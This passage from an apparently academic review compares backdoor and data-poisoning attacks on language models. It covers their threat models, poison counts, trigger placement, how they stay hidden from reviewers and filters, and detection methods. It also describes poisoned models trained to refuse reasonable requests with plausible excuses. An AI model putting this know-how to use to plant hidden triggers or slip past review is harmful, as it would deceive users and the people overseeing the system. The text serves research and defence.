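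The defence needs clean data, but in the paper's scenario the victim outsources training partly because it is short of training examples. It is also unclear why a defender who can get a clean BERT from its official source could not get a clean LLaMA the same way and fine-tune that instead. The defence is most useful when the suspect model has something the official version lacks, such as costly training in a specialist field.

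### Attackers who write the prompt

In ICLAttack, the attacker sets up the system and writes the demonstrations in its prompt, while users can only submit queries. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a spam filter run by an outside company, whose customers never see the demonstrations.

The attack has two versions:

- **Poisoned examples.** The attacker adds a trigger sentence to some of the demonstrations that carry the target label, and leaves their labels unchanged. A query gets the target label only if it contains the same sentence. A spammer who knew the trigger could put it in a message to get past the filter.
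- **Poisoned prompts.** The attacker leaves the text of the demonstrations alone and changes the wording that introduces the label in some of them. The same wording then goes around the user's query, so the user's own text needs no trigger.

The attack's average success rate on OPT models was 95.0% across three classification datasets. The demonstrations caused this, because in a test on three of these models, the trigger sentence produced the target label less than 3% of the time when the demonstrations were clean. The attack also worked on much larger models, though its success rate fell to between 81% and 87% on the 180-billion-parameter Falcon.

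The success of the first version depends heavily on where the trigger appears. On one OPT model, moving the trigger within the text cut the attack success rate from 99.78% to 36.19% or less. This version also requires many poisoned demonstrations. The attacker altered four to six of the roughly 10 to 12 in each prompt.

The second version has the same limitation as ProAttack. The attacker would be noticed if every query used the trigger wording, so they must switch the prompt for chosen queries.

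Not every ICLAttack experiment used correct labels. When Zhao and colleagues tested the attack on GPT-4 with a summary-writing task, they changed the demonstrations' labels and added biased instructions. The attack success rate was 92.67%.

### Whether such a powerful attacker needs a backdoor

An attacker who runs a spam filter can let certain messages through directly, so it is not obvious why they would poison demonstrations, let alone keep the labels correct. It is also unclear why an attacker who runs the victim's training would keep the labels correct, since the victim may never see the data.

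Part of this objection has a good answer when training is outsourced. The attacker eventually hands over the model, and the victim runs it on other machines. The attacker can then no longer change its outputs directly, but a backdoor in the weights is a way to keep some influence. This explains why the attacker wants a backdoor, but not why the labels should be correct. Correct labels would help if the victim asked to inspect the training data afterwards. They would help less if the victim had supplied the data and kept a copy, because comparing the two versions would reveal the altered text even if the labels were correct.

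ICLAttack's threat model is harder to justify. Zhao and colleagues argue that all backdoor research has to assume some access, and that many real systems let users only submit queries. This makes the attacker's access plausible, but it doesn't explain why someone with that access would need a backdoor.

A better reply is to imagine a weaker attacker. Suppose a company hires a contractor to write the demonstrations for its spam filter, and an employee reviews them before use. The contractor cannot change the company's software. The reviewer would reject an instruction to let certain messages through, but demonstrations with correct labels are more likely to pass review.

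This contractor could use the version with poisoned examples, because it changes only the demonstrations and the spammer supplies the trigger later. The version with poisoned prompts would be much harder, since someone has to switch the wording for particular queries while the system is running. Zhao and colleagues describe this second version as closer to real applications, but it is also the version that most requires the attacker to control the software.

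The contractor would still have to get past the reviewer, who could easily miss a sentence that appears in a few dozen of 6,920 training examples. The sentence is much easier to spot when it appears in four or more of a dozen demonstrations, all with the same label.

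## Comparison with other work on poisoned instruction tuning

Most attackers in Zhao's threat models run the training, release the weights or set the wording of every prompt. Research on poisoned instruction tuning usually assumes a weaker attacker, who adds examples to a dataset that many people contribute to and has no further control over the model. This attacker can still cause widespread damage if the backdoor spreads to other tasks.

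### Poison that spreads between tasks

Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, assume the attacker can place 50 to 500 examples in a much larger pool but cannot see the victim's weights. The trigger is a phrase users would write anyway, such as a famous name, so they can set off the backdoor without knowing it. For example, an attacker could make a model rate hostile posts about one politician as positive.

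In the main experiment, Wan and colleagues trained Tk-Instruct, an instruction-following version of Google's T5 model, on ten datasets for judging sentiment or toxicity, each with about 500 examples. They spread the poisoned examples over five of the datasets and tested the model on 13 other classification tasks. With 100 wrongly labeled examples, about 2% of the training data, the 3-billion-parameter model classified 92.8% of negative texts containing the trigger as positive. Accuracy on ordinary inputs did not fall.

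Correct labels made the attack much weaker. The success rate was 55.6% with 100 correctly labeled examples, 71.6% with 200 and 77.6% with 400. Even 400 correctly labeled examples were less effective than 100 mislabeled ones.

Wan and colleagues also tried to make the model fail at any task when the trigger appeared, by poisoning the training data with wrong answers. They trained on 756 tasks and tested on 119 others. With 756 poisoned examples from only two tasks, inserting the trigger lowered scores by 10.6 points, only slightly more than the 8.1 points for a model trained without poison. When the same number of examples came from 36 tasks, the drop was 43 to 46 points. An attacker with access to only one or two datasets would therefore have achieved little in this test, even with hundreds of poisoned examples.

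The effect of model size depended on the attacker's aim. Larger models were more vulnerable to the attack on sentiment, and the smallest, with 770 million parameters, reached only 24.8% with correct labels. But when the aim was to make the model fail at everything, the smallest model lost more than the largest, which had 11 billion parameters (36.9 points against 25.0).

The defences all had a cost, and Wan and colleagues tested them against wrongly labeled poison:

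- Removing the 6.3% of training examples with the highest loss, meaning those the model predicted worst, caught half of the poison. After retraining, the attack succeeded 35.2% of the time and ordinary accuracy was 3.0 points lower.
- Stopping the training early cut attack success to 21.4%, at a cost of 4.5 points of accuracy.
- Training more slowly cut it to 29.9%, at a cost of 8.0 points.

The loss filter works only if the defender measures loss early in training. After six passes through the data, catching half of the poison meant removing 53.2% of the dataset, which is no better than deleting examples at random. Zhao's defence, CbatD, instead looks for examples with the lowest loss. Both approaches can make sense, since a mislabelled example is hard to predict at first, while a correctly labelled one with a trigger has two clues to its label. But a defender who misjudged whether the attacker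 had mislabelled the poison would remove the wrong examples.

### Slanted answers without a trigger

*On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning* (Shu et al., 2023) studies an attacker who wants to change how a model behaves for everyone. The attacker takes ordinary instructions from a dataset and has another language model write slanted answers to them. In one version the answers mention a fast-food brand, and in the other they refuse reasonable requests with plausible excuses.

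This attack has no trigger, so it is not a backdoor in the usual sense, and an ASR cannot be computed over triggered inputs. Shu and colleagues instead measured how many of the model's answers named the brand, or refused and gave a reason. The attacker doesn't need access to the finished system, whereas ProAttack needs someone to switch the prompt. The drawback is that ordinary questions elicit the behaviour, so a developer who asked a few hundred of them might notice that the model kept mentioning the same brand.

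Shu and colleagues poisoned 520 to 5,200 examples (1% to 10%) in a dataset of 52,000. They trained three sizes of OPT, from 350 million to 6.7 billion parameters, and 7-billion-parameter versions of LLaMA and Llama 2. Brand mentions became more common as the poisoning rate rose, and larger OPT models were more susceptible. Llama 2 was more resistant than the other models of similar size at rates up to 5%. The middle-sized OPT model learned excessive refusal most quickly, so the effect of size was again inconsistent.

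The poisoned answers read well by one measure, perplexity, which is lower when a language model can predict the text more easily. The original answers scored 3.90, the brand answers 4.86 and the refusals 3.68, while inserting the brand at random places gave 7.38. But fluent answers can still be unhelpful. When GPT-4 graded sample answers, clean ones averaged 8.07, those with the brand 7.95 and refusals 4.36. A developer who filtered the data by such grades could remove many of the refusals, but would also lose some good answers because the grades varied so much.

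Shu and colleagues also report that poisoning hardly changed the models' scores on standard tests. The scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, are weak evidence of stealth. The 1.3-billion-parameter model scored 25.39% without poison and 25.36% when 10% of the data was poisoned to make it mention a brand. Each question has four options, so guessing gives about 25%, and poisoning could hardly have lowered the model's score.

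### Poisoned instructions

*Instructions as Backdoors* (Xu, Ma and colleagues, 2023) describes the attack most similar to ProAttack. The attacker changes only the instruction that accompanies some of the examples, not the texts or labels. In the most successful version, ChatGPT writes a plausible alternative instruction, which becomes the trigger. On FLAN-T5, an instruction-tuned model from Google, this version had an average ASR of 95.36% over four classification datasets, compared with 45.97% for the best of five attacks that altered the texts instead.

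Some of the weaker results probably include ordinary errors. On the hate-speech dataset, three unrelated word triggers all had an attack success rate of about 35%, which looks more like a shared error rate than three equally successful backdoors.

Xu and colleagues' attack differs from ProAttack in several ways:

- **Control.** The attacker is one contributor among many, and the other instructions come from a public collection. In ProAttack, the attacker also sets the wording of the clean examples.
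- **Amount.** Poisoning rates start at 1%, compared with 7% to 14.5% in ProAttack's main experiments.
- **Models.** Xu and colleagues tested models that generate text, with up to 70 billion parameters. ProAttack's main experiments used BERT.
- **Transfer.** Models that learned the backdoor from one dataset also gave the target label on 15 other datasets. Xu and colleagues counted every such answer as a success, which could include some that were correct.
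- **Persistence.** After the victim fine-tuned the model further on a different dataset, the ASR was still between 74% and 100%. This agrees with Zhao's finding that backdoors in released weights can survive later training.

The attack shares ProAttack's practical weakness, since someone must use the trigger wording when the model is running.

How a company divides the work can explain why an attacker would leave the labels correct. Raghuram, Kesidis and Miller (2024), in *A Study of Backdoors in Instruction Fine-tuned Language Models*, point out that some crowd workers may only write instructions for examples the company supplies, so they cannot change the labels. Workers who only supply answers can poison the data only by giving false answers. The restriction on instruction writers justifies the clean-label condition better than Zhao's outsourcing scenarios do.

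The filter ONION, which looks for out-of-place words, lowered the ASR of the ChatGPT-written instructions by less than four points on every dataset. Other measures helped more. On film reviews, the attack succeeded 96.5% of the time with the base 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 and 76.3% with the chat version, which Meta had also trained on human feedback. Adding clean demonstrations to the chat version's prompt lowered the rate to 42.2%. Demonstrations can therefore weaken a backdoor, although ICLAttack uses them to create one.

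### Seven attackers compared

The amounts in the table come from each paper's main experiments.

| Attack | What the attacker controls | Amount poisoned | Labels | Who supplies the trigger | Tasks | Hidden from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProAttack | Prompt wording throughout the training data | 1,000–9,000 examples (7–14.5%) | Correct class | Whoever sets the prompt | One classification task at a time | People who read the data |
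| Weight poisoning | All weights before release | 800–1,500 examples | Correct class | Whoever writes the input | Classification | A victim who fine-tunes the model |
| Weak-to-strong | The whole training run | About 1,000 examples (14.5%) on SST-2 | Correct class | Whoever writes the input | Classification, summaries, mathematics | The customer who ordered the training |
| ICLAttack | Demonstrations and prompt format | 4–6 of about 10–12 demonstrations | Mostly correct class | The user or the system's prompt | Mainly classification | Users who only send queries |
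| Wan and colleagues | Some contributed examples | 20–400 examples in the sentiment tests (100 is about 2%) | Plausible or wrong | Any user who mentions the phrase | Many, including unseen tasks | People who read the data, if labels are plausible |
| Shu and colleagues | Answers in some contributed examples | 520–5,200 examples (1–10%) | Plausible answer | Nobody | Open-ended instructions | People who read the data, and users |
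| Xu and colleagues | Instructions in some contributed examples | From 1% | Correct class | Whoever writes the instruction | Classification, with transfer to other tasks | People who read the data |

The meaning of "clean-label" varies among these papers. In Zhao's classification experiments, it means that each text keeps its correct class, which a reader can check.

Wan and colleagues also require correct labels, but they use the requirement as a filter. They searched for texts labeled positive that a language model classifies as negative, since these should have the most influence in training. Many of the texts they found were mislabeled, and they removed those by hand. The remaining examples were often only slightly positive, so a reader might accept each label without being sure of it.

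Shu and colleagues use instructions that mostly have no single correct answer, and they call an example clean-label if its answer is meaningful and grammatical. The answer need not be true, and it can be an unnecessary refusal. In a classification task, the nearest equivalent would be a wrong label with a plausible justification. Success with such answers is therefore no evidence that an attack would work with correct class labels.

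### Percentages and counts

Most of these papers give the amount of poison as a percentage, which suggests that an attacker needs more examples for a larger dataset. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They first trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. At every size, 250 poisoned documents planted a backdoor, although the largest model saw more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. The attack failed with 100 documents.

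They found much the same in fine-tuning. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present, with datasets of 1,000 to 100,000 examples. Success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. They fitted this formula to the results, where *n* is the size of the dataset and *m* is the number of poisoned examples:

ASR = 0.86 × *n*^(−0.86^*m*)

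As *m* grows, 0.86^*m* approaches zero and dataset size matters less. According to the formula, an ASR of 80% takes about 30 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 34 in a dataset of 100,000. The poisoning rate falls from 3% to 0.034%, but the attacker needs only about four more examples. Souly and colleagues caution that other formulas could fit the same data.

The number of poisoned examples needed is constant only if the training stays the same. In a test with GPT-3.5, it rose from 20 to 90 for an ASR above 80% as the researchers lowered the learning rate, which sets how strongly each example changes the model. The order of the data mattered too. When all the poison came at the start of fine-tuning, the clean examples that followed mostly removed the backdoor.

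These results give a different view of ProAttack's poisoning rates. In its main experiments, AG's News had the lowest rate, 7.0%, but the most poisoned examples, 9,000. If the count matters most, this was the heaviest of the three attacks and may have used far more poisoned examples than it needed. Zhao and colleagues didn't hold the count fixed while varying the dataset size, so their experiments can't show whether the count or the rate matters more.

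Other clean-label results suggest that ProAttack's 1,000 examples on SST-2 were more than necessary. Raghuram and colleagues reached an ASR of 99.23% on the same film reviews with 181 correctly labeled examples. Their reported poisoning rate of 5% is a share of the positive reviews only, and equals roughly 2.6% of the whole dataset. Their trigger was a phrase in the text and their model was a small FLAN-T5, so the comparison with ProAttack is only approximate.

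We can't conclude that 30 or even 250 examples are enough for Zhao's attacks, because Souly and colleagues let the attacker change the answers freely and did not test attacks that keep the labels correct. More clean data might weaken a clean-label trigger more than one paired with changed answers, because a model that has learned to classify the text well gains less from an extra clue.

The number of poisoned examples is a better guide than the percentage to whether an attack will work, but the percentage better indicates whether a reader will notice it. Someone who reads 100 random examples will see about 14 poisoned ones at ProAttack's rate on SST-2. If an attacker has poisoned 100 examples out of 100,000, the same reader will probably see none.

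Model size may also affect how much poison an attacker needs. Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, fine-tuned 24 open models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on datasets of 5,000 examples, with up to 2% poison. Larger models generally learned the unwanted behaviour faster. The evidence was weakest for the only dataset with a backdoor, which trained models to write insecure code when the prompt gave a certain year. On that dataset, the trend was not statistically significant at the end of training (*p* = 0.129) unless the researchers left out Gemma 2, a model series that seemed to follow the opposite pattern on the other datasets.

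If the general trend holds for clean-label attacks, an attacker would need less poison against a modern model than ProAttack's BERT experiments used. However, Bowen and colleagues did not test clean-label attacks, and Wan and colleagues found mixed results, so the trend may not hold.

### Detection and incomplete threat models

A threat model also covers what the defender knows and can inspect. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) assume a defender who has the model's weights and knows which behaviour to worry about, but has no training data or clean model for comparison and doesn't know the trigger. They consider it unrealistic to assume trusted data or a clean reference model. Zhao's defences make such assumptions, as PSIM needs clean data and W2SDefense needs both clean data and a small clean model.

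Hughes and colleagues built about 800 backdoored models, with 1 to 70 billion parameters, and tried to recover the triggers. Methods that adjust an input step by step to provoke the bad behaviour found other strings that made the model misbehave, but never the planted trigger. A simpler method tried about 24,000 words and word fragments one at a time and ranked them by attack success rate. The planted trigger came first in 14 of 28 cases.

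This is less impressive than it seems, because the researchers had added the planted trigger to the list, and a real defender would have to think of it. That might be possible when the trigger is a single word or a famous name, as in the attack by Wan and colleagues. It would be much harder for ProAttack or the attack by Xu and colleagues, where the trigger is the wording of a whole prompt. The slanted answers in the attack by Shu and colleagues have no trigger to find.

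A high attack success rate doesn't prove that someone planted a trigger. In one model that classified requests as safe or unsafe, 97% of random candidate triggers flipped the answer. Hughes and colleagues argue that such a fragile model is suspicious in itself. In some backdoored models, they also saw unusual shifts in scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models avoid common falsehoods. Shu and colleagues found no such shift in their poisoned models, so a normal score would not rule out poisoning.

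Even a complete description of the training data and the defender does not cover how the trigger reaches the finished system. In *Stealthy Backdoor Attacks against LLMs Based on Natural Style Triggers*, Wei, Fan and colleagues (2026) complain that earlier work rarely explains how text containing a trigger would enter a real application during normal use. They cite ICLAttack and the attack by Xu and colleagues as examples.

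The complaint is fair for attacks that use the wording of the prompt as the trigger, including ProAttack, because the papers don't explain who would switch the wording for chosen inputs. It is less fair for the version of ICLAttack that puts the trigger in the user's text, since an attacker may write that text, as a spammer does when sending email through a spam filter. Wan and colleagues avoid the problem by choosing trigger phrases that people already use.
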